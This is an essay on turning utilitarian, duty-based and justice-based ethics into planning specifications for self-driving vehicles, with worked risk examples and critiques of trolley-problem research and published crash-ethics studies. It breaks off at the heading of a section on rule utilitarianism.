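# Utilitarian, duty-based and justice-based ethics as specifications for self-driving vehicles

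## How can an ethical theory become a rule for a vehicle?

In a self-driving vehicle, software does all the driving in the conditions the vehicle was built for. The software sets the speed, the distance to the car ahead and the path around anything in the way. Each of these settings makes a collision slightly more likely for some people and slightly less likely for others, and no setting removes the danger. Goodall (2014) noted in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* that a passenger car at 100 km/h needs about three seconds to stop and a loaded tractor-trailer about eight. Nobody can predict exactly what every driver and pedestrian nearby will do in that time. In 2018 an experimental self-driving car operated by the ride-hailing company Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a street in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car.

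The risk to a person is the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm. Software that distributes risk has an answer built into it to the moral question of whose risk counts and how much. Moral philosophers have developed several answers. Utilitarians judge acts by their consequences for everyone. Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they would lead to a better result. Theorists of justice look at how benefits and burdens fall on each person. To guide a vehicle, any of these answers has to become a specification, which is a statement of what the vehicle must do or aim at that is precise enough to program, train for or test. How much of a theory a specification can preserve depends partly on how driving software works.

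### How the planner works

The classical design, described in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), is a chain of modules. A perception module uses sensor data to detect and classify the objects around the vehicle and estimate their positions and speeds. A prediction module forecasts their movements over the next several seconds. A planning module produces a path for the vehicle, and a control layer turns that path into commands for steering, throttle and brakes. *Algorithmic Decision-Making in AVs* (Lim and Taeihagh, 2019) divides planning into three parts. Mission planning picks the route, behavioural planning chooses manoeuvres such as a lane change, and motion planning works out the movements needed to carry them out.

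Most of the ethical argument concerns the planner, the software that generates possible paths for the next few seconds and picks one. *RACP* (2024) describes a common design. The planner first samples a range of end states, in which the vehicle keeps its speed, accelerates or yields while staying in its lane, changing lanes or edging sideways. It connects the vehicle's present position to each end state to produce candidate paths. It then discards any path that violates a constraint, which is a condition a path must meet however well it scores otherwise. Some constraints are physical (a car cannot turn at a right angle at 50 km/h), and others forbid collisions. In *Safe planning and control under uncertainty for self-driving* (2020), the software checks for collisions at sampled times. It compares the vehicle's position 0.1 seconds ahead with each obstacle's predicted position at that time,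 repeats this for the other sampled times, and discards any path with an overlap.

A cost function, a formula that gives each possible path a number, ranks the paths that remain, and the planner picks the lowest. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) lists the usual ingredients as distance, passenger comfort, safety, energy use and the probability of collision. In simplified form the formula is a weighted sum:

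cost of a path = w₁ × risk + w₂ × delay + w₃ × discomfort

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much delay or discomfort the planner will accept for a given reduction in risk. Once the vehicle starts along the chosen path, new sensor data arrive and the cycle repeats many times a second. In an emergency, the planner therefore makes a long series of small choices and can revise each one as the people on the road move.

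### Where a theory can enter

The most obvious place to put an ethical theory in a vehicle is the cost function, where the designer decides whose risk to count. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, point out that earlier planners mostly counted risk from the vehicle's own side, although a collision between a car and a cyclist is far worse for the cyclist. They built a planner with three settings. The egoistic setting counts only the risk to the vehicle, the altruistic setting counts only the risk to other road users, and the collective setting takes the plain average of the two. At one simulated T-junction, the vehicle had to turn left across traffic. With only the setting changed, it stopped for another car under the altruistic and collective settings and turned ahead of that car under the egoistic one. Even the plain average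 is a moral weighting, since a designer could just as easily have counted other people's risk double.

A constraint rules out a path regardless of what the path would save, whereas a weighted sum lets a large enough saving in one term offset almost any harm in another. Constraints therefore suit prohibitions, but sometimes every available path breaks one. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger et al., 2022) describes a planner that builds its risk term from four ethical principles and includes a maximum acceptable risk. The planner needs a separate cost function for emergencies, when no path stays below that maximum. A specification made only of prohibitions also needs a further rule for emergencies, or the vehicle will have no instruction when it has the least time to respond.

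Designers can also rank rules by priority. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a method they used on the cars of nuTonomy, which is owned by the car-parts maker Aptiv. A rulebook is a ranked set of rules, each of which measures how badly a possible outcome violates it. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) gives typical examples, such as keeping clear of pedestrians, staying in lane and obeying the speed limit. Two rules can have equal priority, or the designers may leave them unranked against each other, in which case the rulebook alone may not settle which of two paths is better.

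A vehicle that follows a strict ranking may risk a severe crash for a small chance of avoiding a mild one. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, considered a proposal by the engineers Christian Gerdes and Sarah Thornton for a vehicle that avoids pedestrians and cyclists first, other vehicles second and objects third. If a crash with another car were likely, this vehicle might accelerate for a 1% chance of avoiding it, even though braking would lead to a certain but much milder collision. This can happen because the rule is based only on whether a collision occurs. A rule that measures how serious a violation is, as in a rulebook, can count a slow impact as less bad than a fast one, but someone then has to decide how much less.

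Many recent systems contain few hand-written rules of this sort. In end-to-end driving, a neural network learns to turn sensor data into a path or a steering command. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) names imitation learning and reinforcement learning as the two main ways of training such a network. In imitation learning, the network learns to reproduce recorded driving, usually by skilled humans. In reinforcement learning, it learns to favour behaviour that earns rewards the designers have defined. Designers can build in a moral theory by choosing which drivers to copy or which outcomes to reward. They can also do this unintentionally; for example, if the recorded drivers pass cyclists closely, the network will tend to do the same. Lim and Taeihagh warn that bias in the data can lead software to put the safety of some groups of road users ahead of that of others.

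The last place a theory can be applied is in the designers' choice of rule. A company or a regulator can compare several candidate rules, work out how each would perform over years of traffic, and install the one the theory favours. The vehicle then follows that rule, though the theory itself appears nowhere in its code. A vehicle without an ethical theory in its software still has a policy because, as Hübner and White (2018) observe in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, it will react somehow in an unavoidable accident, whether its programming covers the case explicitly or the general control set-up determines the reaction by default.

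### The theories, and two things they could be for

Nyholm (2018), in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, describes the core of utilitarian ethics as maximising overall happiness while minimising overall suffering. Act utilitarianism applies this directly to each situation, so the right act is the one with the best consequences there. For a vehicle, the situation is the street it is on and the people nearby over the next few seconds.

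Rule utilitarianism applies the test of consequences to rules instead of individual acts. The right act is the one required by the rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences. Following such a rule can produce a worse result than some alternative in a particular case, but on this view the driver should still follow it.

Preference utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that best satisfies the preferences of everyone affected. On this view, a consequence is good when people get what they want. A preference utilitarian can apply the test either to single acts or to general rules.

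Deontology is the family of views on which duties or rights require some acts and forbid others, even when acting otherwise would lead to a better outcome. Immanuel Kant, whose version is the best known, argued that people must act only on principles that could serve as laws for everyone, and must never treat anyone merely as a means to someone else's ends. Other versions start from particular rights, such as a right not to be killed.

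Theories of justice concern how benefits and burdens fall on each person, including those who lose out when the overall outcome is favourable. Two ideas from the political philosopher John Rawls recur in the debate on vehicles. The original position is an imagined agreement among people who do not know which person in the situation they will be, so nobody can tailor the terms to suit themselves. Maximin is the rule of comparing the worst-off person under each option and choosing the option where that person fares best.

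Each of these theories could serve a vehicle as a criterion of rightness, which explains what makes an act right, or as a decision procedure, which is a method for working out what to do. Mixing up the two causes much confusion. *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) takes this old distinction from the literature on utilitarianism. A utilitarian may believe that only happiness makes acts right and still advise people against calculating it, because people who cultivate gratitude and generosity may bring about more happiness. Similarly, if a vehicle's sensors often misjudge distances, following a few rigid constraints might produce better results by a utilitarian standard than calculating expected harm from bad data. A deontologist could accept a cost function as long as it ranks only the paths that the duties permit.

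It also matters who chooses. Nyholm asks whether the moral agent is the car, the person who designs it or the body that allows it on the road. The car faces one situation at a time, while the designer and the regulator set a policy for millions of situations, so a theory that judges choices by their consequences can support a different choice for the car than for the designer or regulator.

### One emergency with fixed numbers

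Applying the theories to the same case shows how they lead to different choices. A self-driving vehicle is carrying one passenger along a two-way street when a pedestrian steps out against the signal, too close for the vehicle to stop in time. A car with only its driver aboard is coming the other way, and a bystander is standing on the pavement. The planner has three paths left: brake and stay in the lane, cross into the oncoming lane, or mount the pavement. The table gives each person's probability of death on each path.

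| Manoeuvre | Passenger | Pedestrian who stepped out | Oncoming driver | Bystander on the pavement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Cross into the oncoming lane | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Mount the pavement | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.20 |

All the numbers are invented. They come from no crash data, and their only job is to pull the theories apart.

Each entry combines two probabilities. The 0.40 for the pedestrian could be the product of a 0.8 chance that the vehicle hits her and a 0.5 chance that the impact kills her. If death is the only harm that counts, and every death counts as one, the entry is that person's risk. A working planner would also have to put numbers on injuries, and all of these figures would have some margin of error.

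The numbers don't include some facts about the four people. The pedestrian crossed against the signal. The passenger chose to ride and gains from the trip. The oncoming driver and the bystander are uninvolved persons, meaning that each is in danger only if the vehicle redirects the danger towards them, so both have a zero in the top row. One of the main disagreements between the theories is whether any of these facts should affect the choice.

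### The trolley problem and its critics

In 1967 the philosopher Philippa Foot described a famous early case of this kind, in which a trolley's brakes have failed. The driver can stay on the track and kill five workmen, or steer onto another track and kill one. Most people think he may steer onto the other track. Foot compared this with the case of a surgeon who could kill one patient and use the organs to save five others, which almost everyone thinks is wrong. Judith Jarvis Thomson later added variants, including one in which a bystander could stop the trolley by pushing a heavy man off a bridge into its path. Strictly speaking, the trolley problem is to explain why killing one person to save five seems permissible in some of these cases and wrong in others.

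Around 2015, newspapers and academics began to replace the trolley in the trolley problem with a self-driving vehicle. In Goodall's version, a child runs into the road in front of a tunnel, and the car must either hit the child or kill its occupant by swerving into the tunnel entrance.

Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids argued in 2016 that trolley cases are a poor comparison for programming self-driving vehicles, and Nyholm restates their three reasons. First, people responding to a trolley case consider only a few factors and ignore everything else, whereas a programmer has to deal with the whole messy situation. Second, trolley cases set aside moral and legal responsibility, which are among the central questions in traffic. Third, the outcomes in a trolley case are certain, while a programmer working years ahead does not know what situations the vehicle will face and has to estimate risks.

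The emergency in the table avoids the objection about certainty because it includes probabilities, and it partly addresses the one about responsibility because it records who ignored the signal. The objection about few factors still applies because three paths and four people are a drastic simplification, and any real sensor would give the figure 0.12 with an error bar.

Other critics doubt that vehicles will ever face such choices. Johannes Himmelreich argued that a vehicle is unlikely to be moving both fast enough to face a dilemma and slowly enough to control the outcome. *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (Nyholm, 2023) reports that Rebecca Davnall went further, arguing that braking hard will always be safer than swerving for a vehicle in working order with people or cars inside its braking distance. If she is right, the two lower rows of the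 table never describe a sensible option. Her claim is empirical, so settling it requires evidence about tyres, steering and braking distances rather than ethical argument.

Because of this mismatch, Goodall proposed risk management as a better frame. A risk analyst lists the bad events that could follow from each action, multiplies the magnitude of each event by its probability, and compares the totals across actions. His example is from a patent awarded to Google in 2015. A self-driving vehicle is waiting behind a large truck that hides the traffic light, and could move into the left lane to see it. The patent assigns a collision with an oncoming vehicle a magnitude of 20,000 and a probability of 0.01%, which gives a penalty of 2. Hitting a pedestrian has a magnitude of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001%, for a penalty of 1. Losing the view from the camera's current position has a magnitude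 of 10 and a probability of 10%, which also gives a penalty of 1.

If the vehicle has a right turn planned at the light, moving left will certainly interfere with it, and the patent's table sets the penalty for that at 50. All the other entries, including the dangers to life, add up to 8. Goodall cautions that the magnitudes are only examples, and they should not be taken as a company's values. They do show that the ethics of such a method depend on who sets the magnitudes and by what standard, since the rest is simple multiplication.

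Goodall sees advantages in the method because investigators can trace a vehicle's calculation after a crash and because it always recommends some action. A vehicle bound by conflicting rules may simply stop, which is dangerous on a fast road. He also acknowledges that risk management rests on utilitarianism. Adopting it therefore does not avoid the dispute between the theories. A deontologist who objects to adding one person's risk to another's will also object to the total in the patent's table.

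Keeling defended the trolley cases against the charge of irrelevance without claiming that they will happen. He compared them to the ideal gas law, which describes well enough how pressure, volume and temperature depend on one another in many real gases, even though no ideal gases exist. He argued that imaginary cases can similarly isolate the properties of an act that bear on whether it is permissible.

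Two cases challenge the claim that avoiding harm is the main goal of any driver, human or machine. If harm were all that mattered, Foot's surgeon would have to kill his patient. In Keeling's case, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd of pedestrians. A self-driving vehicle can brake, in which case he will slide into them and kill them, or accelerate into him, which would kill him and save the crowd. Keeling says the vehicle is surely allowed to brake. If so, something besides the amount of harm matters, perhaps the difference between doing harm and allowing it.

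His answer on uncertainty is more technical. In the standard theory of decisions under risk, an agent considers the possible states of the world, gives each a probability and each resulting outcome a value, and picks the action with the highest sum:

expected value of an action = Σ (probability of each state × value of the action's outcome in that state)

Risk enters an expected-value calculation through the probabilities. According to Keeling, trolley cases bear only on the values assigned to outcomes. Someone has to settle those values whether or not the outcome is certain, because calculating expected value is of little use without them.

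The reply succeeds against the claim that trolley cases are useless, but it establishes less than it seems to. Physicists can measure how far a real gas departs from the ideal gas law, but there is no comparable measurement for moral intuitions. Trolley cases also can't be used to study how risk should be shared, because every probability in them is zero or one. Exposing two people to a 0.1 chance of death each gives the same expected number of deaths as exposing one person to a 0.2 chance, yet one option may be fairer. Keeling defines outcomes broadly enough that the fairness of a gamble could count as part of its value, but finding out how much it counts requires cases with probabilities between zero and one.

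He also concedes that one objection is decisive against philosophers who want to program trolley cases into a vehicle as instructions for crashing. The objection is that such algorithms require knowledge that vehicles will not have, and that they suit explicit rules, whereas much of the software learns from data. He still defends using the cases to find criteria of rightness, which philosophers and engineers can consult while they design the system. Goodall is closer to this view than the titles of the two papers suggest, since he too recommends such cases for testing a proposed strategy in situations where it might go wrong.

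### The same question in ordinary driving

Goodall argued in 2014 that drivers often make ethical decisions, because any act that moves risk from one person to another is an ethical one. He was answering the objection that people hardly ever make such decisions at the wheel. His example was a driver who edges over the centre line to give a cyclist more room, which protects the cyclist but puts the driver and anyone coming the other way in a little danger. Choosing how close to pass a pedestrian or how far to stay behind the car ahead is an ethical decision for the same reason.

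Software changes the scale of such choices, because every vehicle in a fleet makes them in the same way. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that passing a cyclist within the lane kills the cyclist once in 25 million passes. Moving over the line cuts this to once in 100 million, but also kills someone in a car once in 100 million passes. No single pass looks like a dilemma, but over a billion passes, staying in the lane kills 40 cyclists, while moving over the line kills 10 cyclists and 10 people in cars. Whoever sets the passing distance chooses between these outcomes without knowing who will die.

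A patent describes a similar choice, in which a vehicle in the middle lane of a freeway has a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. Goodall considers what would happen if the vehicle shifted away from the truck, presumably because hitting the small car would do less damage overall. Over millions of miles, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes and drivers of small cars slightly more. The small-car drivers never consented to this and gain nothing from it. Vehicles could create a similar pattern if they follow light, cheap cars, whose owners may also be poorer, more closely than heavy ones.

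Tolksdorf and colleagues measured how much risk a planner can shift between a vehicle and other road users in everyday scenes like these. They ran 683 simulated scenarios of merging, turning and motorway driving under each setting of their switch. Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective one raised the vehicle's own risk by about 7.5 to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each of the others by 8.4 to 22.3%. The altruistic setting produced the highest total risk because it shifted so much onto the vehicle. The percentages may well differ on a real street, because the simulated road users did not react to the vehicle and the researchers set by hand how uncertain those road users were about its path.

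## What would an act-utilitarian vehicle do?

In an emergency, almost all the consequences that matter to an act utilitarian are injuries and deaths, so an act-utilitarian vehicle would choose the path with the lowest total expected harm to everyone affected.

expected harm of a path = Σ over all people (probability of a collision × harm expected from it)

Each term is one person's risk, and every risk has the same weight. In the emergency on the two-way street, braking gives 0.01 + 0.40 = 0.41 expected deaths. Crossing into the oncoming lane gives 0.12 + 0.05 + 0.12 = 0.29, and mounting the pavement gives 0.02 + 0.02 + 0.20 = 0.24. The act-utilitarian vehicle therefore mounts the pavement. In a hundred such emergencies, about 24 people would die, compared with 41 if the vehicle braked. But 20 of the 24 would be bystanders who had been in no danger.

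The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* separates the classic utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick into eleven claims, two of which bear on this rule. The first, equal consideration, is that a benefit to one person matters as much as a similar benefit to anyone else, so owning the car doesn't give the passenger's risk extra weight. The second is that an act's actual consequences make it right or wrong, whether or not anyone could have foreseen them. No planner can follow that standard, because it has to pick a path before the consequences happen. Some later utilitarians look to foreseeable or likely consequences instead, and their version fits software better. A utilitarian who judges acts by their actual consequences can still use the sum as the best available guess.

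Goodall thinks the theory's advantage for machines is that it is easy to compute. He describes an early program called Jeremy, which scored an action by multiplying the user's estimates of the intensity, duration and probability of its effects on people. Goodall suggests that crash models could supply these estimates in a vehicle.

### Adding up everyone's risk

The collective setting in the planner built by Tolksdorf and colleagues comes close to the utilitarian rule in ordinary traffic. For each other road user, the planner estimates collision risk twice, once from the vehicle's perspective and once from that road user's. The estimates can differ because the same crash injures one party more, as when the front of one car hits the driver's door of another, or because one party can predict the other's movements better. For example, a vehicle overtaking in a driver's blind spot may predict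 exactly where her car is going, while she has no idea that the vehicle is about to cut in.

The researchers used 547 scenarios at T-junctions, 71 at merging points and 65 taken from recorded motorway traffic. They ran each scenario once under the egoistic setting and three times each under the altruistic and collective settings, varying how uncertain other road users were assumed to be about the vehicle's path. Average and peak total risk under the collective setting were equal to or lower than under the egoistic one, but the risk to the vehicle was slightly higher.

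In one merging scenario, the vehicle accelerated into a narrow gap between the first two cars when the other drivers could predict its path well, but slowed down and merged behind the second car when they were less certain. The collective setting reduced progress only slightly. At the T-junctions, the vehicle covered about 52 metres per run under both the egoistic and the collective settings, but only 46 metres under the altruistic setting when the others were most uncertain.

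The collective setting had an advantage because the researchers ranked the settings by the same quantity that it minimises. The more useful result is how much the risk to others fell for a small increase in the vehicle's own risk. A utilitarian would also question the use of separate perspectives. A given collision has one probability on the best available evidence, and a driver's difficulty in seeing the vehicle matters only if it makes her react badly or frightens her.

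The formula also differs from a utilitarian sum in how it counts people. It divides the total risk by the number of other road users before adding a penalty for straying from the planned route and speed. The division changes how much delay the vehicle will accept to reduce risk, though not which path has the lowest risk. When a cyclist is one of 20 road users nearby, her risk has a twentieth of the weight it would have if she were alone, although her death would be just as great a loss. The formula has no term for the number of people in a vehicle, so it does not distinguish a full bus from an empty one. It also leaves out collisions between third parties, such as when a driver swerves into a cyclist because the self-driving vehicle braked in front of him.

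### When the pedestrian may not be there

The sum for the two-way street assumes that the pedestrian is real. Suppose that the perception module may have mistaken a shadow for a person, and let q be the probability of this false detection. If nobody is there, braking has an expected harm of only 0.01, which is the passenger's risk. Mounting the pavement still has an expected harm of 0.22, made up of 0.02 for the passenger and 0.20 for the bystander. Weighting the two possibilities by their probabilities gives:

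braking: 0.01q + 0.41(1 − q) = 0.41 − 0.40q

mounting the pavement: 0.22q + 0.24(1 − q) = 0.24 − 0.02q

The totals for braking and the pavement are equal when q = 0.17 / 0.38, or about 0.45. Braking has the lowest total once the chance of a false detection exceeds about 45%. Crossing into the oncoming lane never has the lowest total, because its total of 0.29 − 0.05q is higher than the pavement's at every value of q.

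The threshold is surprisingly high, since the vehicle would still drive at a real bystander when there is a 40% chance that the pedestrian is a shadow. A utilitarian can answer that a 60% chance that the pedestrian is real is high, and that the calculation already accounts for the doubt. A better answer is that the vehicle can also brake now and check again. At 50 km/h it travels about 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second, and the next sensor readings may show whether the pedestrian is real while the vehicle can still swerve onto the pavement. A full utilitarian calculation would compare the value of that information with the chance of losing the escape route.

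The same arithmetic has the less welcome effect of discounting risks to people the sensors detect poorly. If the software is only 60% sure that the bystander exists, her risk of 0.20 enters the sum as 0.12. A detector that is less confident about people in dark clothing would therefore cause the software to give their safety less weight, though nobody had decided that it should. The utilitarian remedy is a better detector, since the calculation is only as impartial as the probabilities it uses.

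### Predicting injuries in milliseconds

The planner also has to predict how badly each possible collision would hurt people. Pickering and Burnham (2022), in *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making*, tried to make this prediction simple enough to run on board. In their simulation, a vehicle ten metres from a rigid barrier brakes and either stays on course, hitting the barrier, or steers into a group of pedestrians. They varied the initial speed (12, 16 or 20 metres per second), the number of people in the vehicle (none to two) and the number of pedestrians (none to four).

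For the barrier, they simplified a detailed computer model of a 2010 Toyota Yaris to a single mass on a spring. In a test crash, the simple model's prediction of how far the front of the car would crumple was within 4% of the detailed model's. They treated crumpling of more than 0.59 metres as high risk because the damage then reaches the passenger cell. For the pedestrians, they based risk on impact speed alone. They noted that a pedestrian's age and the type of vehicle also affect injury, but held both fixed.

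Pickering and Burnham then placed both kinds of crash on a scale of five severity levels, which score 1, 4, 36, 576 and 14,400 per person. A crash between two levels gets a score in between. Their "Bentham" algorithm steers the vehicle towards whichever crash has the lower total score. Their "Kant" algorithm always keeps the vehicle on its course, which is a questionable reading of Kant.

For each number of occupants, the paper adds up the costs of the 15 combinations of speed and pedestrians. With one occupant, the total was 1,096 for the Bentham algorithm and 1,406 for the Kant algorithm. With two, it was 1,531 and 2,150. The Bentham algorithm could not have had the higher total, because it picks the lower cost in every case and the totals add up those same costs. Three of the 15 combinations have no pedestrians, so the vehicle can avoid the barrier without hitting anyone, which is the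 right choice under almost any moral theory. On the paper's figures, those three combinations account for 281 points of the 310-point difference with one occupant and 430 points of the 619-point difference with two.

The figures for the highest speed also contain an error that changes the vehicle's choice. With two occupants and an initial speed of 20 metres per second, the vehicle hits the barrier at about 62 km/h, which puts the severity about 70% of the way from the third level to the fourth. By the paper's formula, the cost per occupant is 0.705 × 576 + 0.295 × 36, or about 417, which makes 834 for two people. Pickering and Burnham give 390, which comes from swapping the two weights. Hitting two pedestrians costs 476, so the vehicle would hit the barrier under the published figure but the pedestrians under the corrected one. It would still choose the pedestrians if there were three of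 them, at a cost of 715.

A utilitarian can reject that outcome, because the scale may be wrong. But a mistake in one step of a calculation changed who would be hit, and the mistake was not visible in the final number.

Real crash data are also limited. Pickering and Burnham reproduce British figures collected by Cuerden, Richards and Hill from 108 collisions with pedestrians. In these, 13% of injuries were fatal at impact speeds of 40 to 50 km/h, 11% at 50 to 60 km/h and 50% above 60 km/h. The risk of death surely does not fall as speed rises, so the dip from 13% to 11% probably reflects the small sample.

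These percentages matter for the two-way street, where the pedestrian's 0.40 could combine a 0.8 chance of being hit with a 0.5 chance of dying if hit. If braking brought the impact speed below 50 km/h, the chance of dying if hit might be 0.13. The pedestrian's risk would then be about 0.10, and the total for braking would be 0.11. A lower speed would also reduce the bystander's risk, but that risk would have to fall by more than half for the pavement to become the better choice again.

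Utilitarians can reply that every method of choosing a path has to cope with bad predictions, and an explicit calculation at least lets engineers find the mistakes. The calculation also only has to rank the paths correctly, so large errors do no damage when one path is much safer than the others. When the totals are close and the inputs poor, a utilitarian has good reason to stop calculating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Bentham did not expect people to work through his calculus before every moral judgement. Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, argues that consequentialists should prescribe a way of making decisions in which rules dominate. The case is somewhat different for a computer, which has time for calculations that a frightened driver could never do. Its main problem is the quality of the estimates, which faster hardware does not improve.

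### Comparing death with lasting injury

The two-way street example counts only deaths. A working planner would also have to compare deaths with broken legs, brain damage and paralysis. *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act* (Goodall, 2014) describes a case where the choice depends on this comparison. A self-driving vehicle has stopped in front of a pedestrian crossing, and a distracted driver is approaching from behind at 30 miles per hour. The vehicle could escape by moving into the next lane, but the driver might then continue through the crossing and hit a pedestrian. If the vehicle stays, it will absorb much of the impact.

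A utilitarian vehicle would stay, because whiplash is less bad than a pedestrian's death. Goodall adds that it would stay even if the impact left its passenger quadriplegic. He expects most people to find this unacceptable, partly because the passenger has done nothing wrong and may feel entitled to avoid the crash. The survey in *Driving on autopilot* suggests that buyers might well refuse such a vehicle, though their refusal would be an effect of the policy.

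His verdict on quadriplegia holds only if the outcomes are fairly certain and quadriplegia is given a particular weight relative to death. Suppose, using invented figures, that moving away would give the pedestrian a 0.3 chance of death and staying would give the passenger a 0.4 chance of quadriplegia. If quadriplegia counts as w deaths, the utilitarian vehicle stays only when 0.4w is less than 0.3, so w must be below 0.75. A utilitarian who considered quadriplegia nearly as bad as death would have the vehicle move.

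Pickering and Burnham set exchange rates of this kind in their severity scale without discussing them as moral choices. One person at the fourth level counts as much as 16 people at the third. They chose the steep increase to steer the vehicle away from the worst crashes, but no crash data show that the right number is 16 rather than 5 or 50. The scale also treats the point where the passenger cell starts to give way as equal to hitting a pedestrian at about 56 km/h. Moving either threshold would change how many pedestrians the vehicle would hit to protect an occupant.

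The Jeremy program suggests a more principled approach, which is to multiply the intensity of an effect by its duration. An injury that takes away half of a person's wellbeing for 40 years would then count as 20 lost years. Someone still has to decide that the loss is half. *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2025) proposes deriving such values from society's preferences. For an act utilitarian, surveys are at most evidence, because people who have never lived with an injury may misjudge how bad it is. The strongest utilitarian defence is that a vehicle that sometimes risks an injury to prevent a death has an exchange rate between the two whether or not anyone writes it down, and a written rate can be corrected.

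### Whether age and remaining years count

Equal consideration requires giving similar losses the same weight, but losing 60 years of life is a larger loss than losing 10. A utilitarian who cares about the total good in people's lives therefore has a reason to count years of life lost instead of deaths.

Suppose the passenger and the oncoming driver would each live another 40 years, the pedestrian another 10 and the bystander another 60. Multiplying each person's probability of death by the years they have left reverses the ranking of the three paths.

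| Manoeuvre | Expected deaths | Expected years lost |
|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 0.41 | 4.4 |
| Cross into the oncoming lane | 0.29 | 10.1 |
| Mount the pavement | 0.24 | 13.0 |

The vehicle now brakes, and the elderly pedestrian bears nearly all the risk. Older people are also more likely to die from the same impact, which raises the expected number of deaths on any path that endangers them. If the vehicle counts years of life lost, however, each of those deaths adds less to the total.

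Goodall notes that respondents in transport surveys have assigned lower values to the lives of older pedestrians. He warns that a vehicle using these values would violate the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers' code of ethics, which prohibits age discrimination. The law may also prohibit weighing personal characteristics, but neither prohibition shows that the utilitarian reasoning is mistaken.

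Some utilitarians would accept that a vehicle should consider how many years of life each person would lose. Others could reply that a camera image gives only a rough estimate of age and cannot show a heart condition, so counting every death equally is the most reliable approximation. This is a sound reason for treating people equally with present sensors, but it would lose its force if phones began to broadcast their owners' ages to nearby vehicles. People who think an 80-year-old has the same claim to protection as a 20-year-old usually do not want that claim to depend on what a vehicle can detect.

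### Ties and near-ties

Sums of estimated decimals are almost never exactly equal, but they are often close. On the two-way street, the totals for the pavement and the oncoming lane differ by only 0.05. If the bystander's chance of death were 0.26 instead of 0.20, the oncoming lane would become the better choice. An error of that size in a predicted injury would not be unusual.

When the totals for two paths are equal, an act utilitarian has no reason to prefer either and may choose at random. Sidgwick allowed the distribution of benefits to break ties. On the two-way street, his tie-breaker would favour the oncoming lane because it spreads the danger over three people, whereas the pavement puts most of it on one.

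Near-ties also create a practical problem. A planner that recalculates many times a second might select the pavement in one cycle and the oncoming lane in the next, and a vehicle that keeps switching between them may carry out neither manoeuvre properly. Engineers can prevent this by adding a small penalty for changing paths. A utilitarian has good reason to accept this penalty, because the switching itself puts people at risk.

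### Who bears the harm

In Goodall's best-known case, a vehicle cannot avoid hitting one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. The helmeted rider is less likely to suffer a severe brain injury, so a vehicle that minimises harm will hit that rider. Similarly, Goodall argues that a utilitarian vehicle choosing which of two cars to hit would choose the one with the higher safety rating. Because the software makes the same choice every time, it always favours the less protected group at the expense of the better protected one.

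Suppose, for illustration, that a collision kills a helmeted rider with probability 0.20 and an unhelmeted one with probability 0.35. The harm-minimising vehicle always hits the helmeted rider, so her risk is 0.20. If she had not worn a helmet, the two riders would have been tied, and a random choice between them would have made her risk half of 0.35, or 0.175. Wearing the helmet therefore makes her slightly more likely to die in encounters of this kind, although it still protects her in other crashes. It would lower her risk in these encounters only if it cut the chance of dying in a collision by more than half.

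When the website Robohub put the helmet dilemma to the public in its *Autonomous car poll* (2014), participants preferred to leave the choice to chance. A utilitarian can accept chance only when the options are equally good, and here they are not. With the same invented numbers, tossing a coin gives 0.275 expected deaths per encounter, compared with 0.20 when the vehicle always hits the helmeted rider. The philosopher Patrick Lin, whose article prompted the poll, worried that software which selects one kind of road user to hit looks like a targeting algorithm.

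A utilitarian would reply that the vehicle is not punishing anyone for wearing a helmet. It gives both riders' lives equal weight, and ignoring the helmet would cause 75 more deaths in every thousand such encounters. If vehicles generally behaved this way, riders might stop wearing helmets, but one vehicle's choice hardly changes what riders wear. An act utilitarian who considers only the case at hand must therefore accept the result. The extra deaths make this a serious reply, but it does not address the complaint that the careful rider is worse off because she was careful.

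The bystander on the pavement has a similar complaint. She neither stepped into the road nor chose to ride in the vehicle, yet it exposes her to half the risk of death that the pedestrian would have faced if it had braked. Many utilitarians accept equally unwelcome verdicts in cases such as Foot's surgeon. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argue that moral intuitions evolved for normal situations and deserve little trust in such unrealistic ones. This defence is weaker for the vehicle, because its case requires only a busy street and a vehicle that cannot stop in time. In the surgeon's case, killing one patient for his organs clearly produces the best outcome only under implausible assumptions about secrecy and medical certainty.

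Another traditional utilitarian argument for fairness is that extra goods do less for people who already have plenty. This supports sharing money more evenly, but it gives little reason to do the same with the risk of death. Raising someone's chance of dying from 0 to 0.1 adds as many expected deaths as raising it from 0.1 to 0.2, so spreading the risk doesn't reduce the expected number of deaths.

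Some consequentialists revise the theory of value instead. Prioritarians give more weight to benefits for people who are worse off, and others count a killing as worse than a death that nobody inflicted. A planner could do something similar by multiplying the risk to uninvolved people by a number k. On the two-way street, the pavement would remain the best choice while k was below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 2, the vehicle would cross into the oncoming lane, and above 2 it would brake. The revised rule still adds up consequences, but it no longer gives equal losses equal weight, and who is put in danger depends on the choice of k. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, depart further from the plain sum by having the vehicle weigh the different moral claims that road users have on its behaviour.

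## What would a rule-utilitarian vehicle do?

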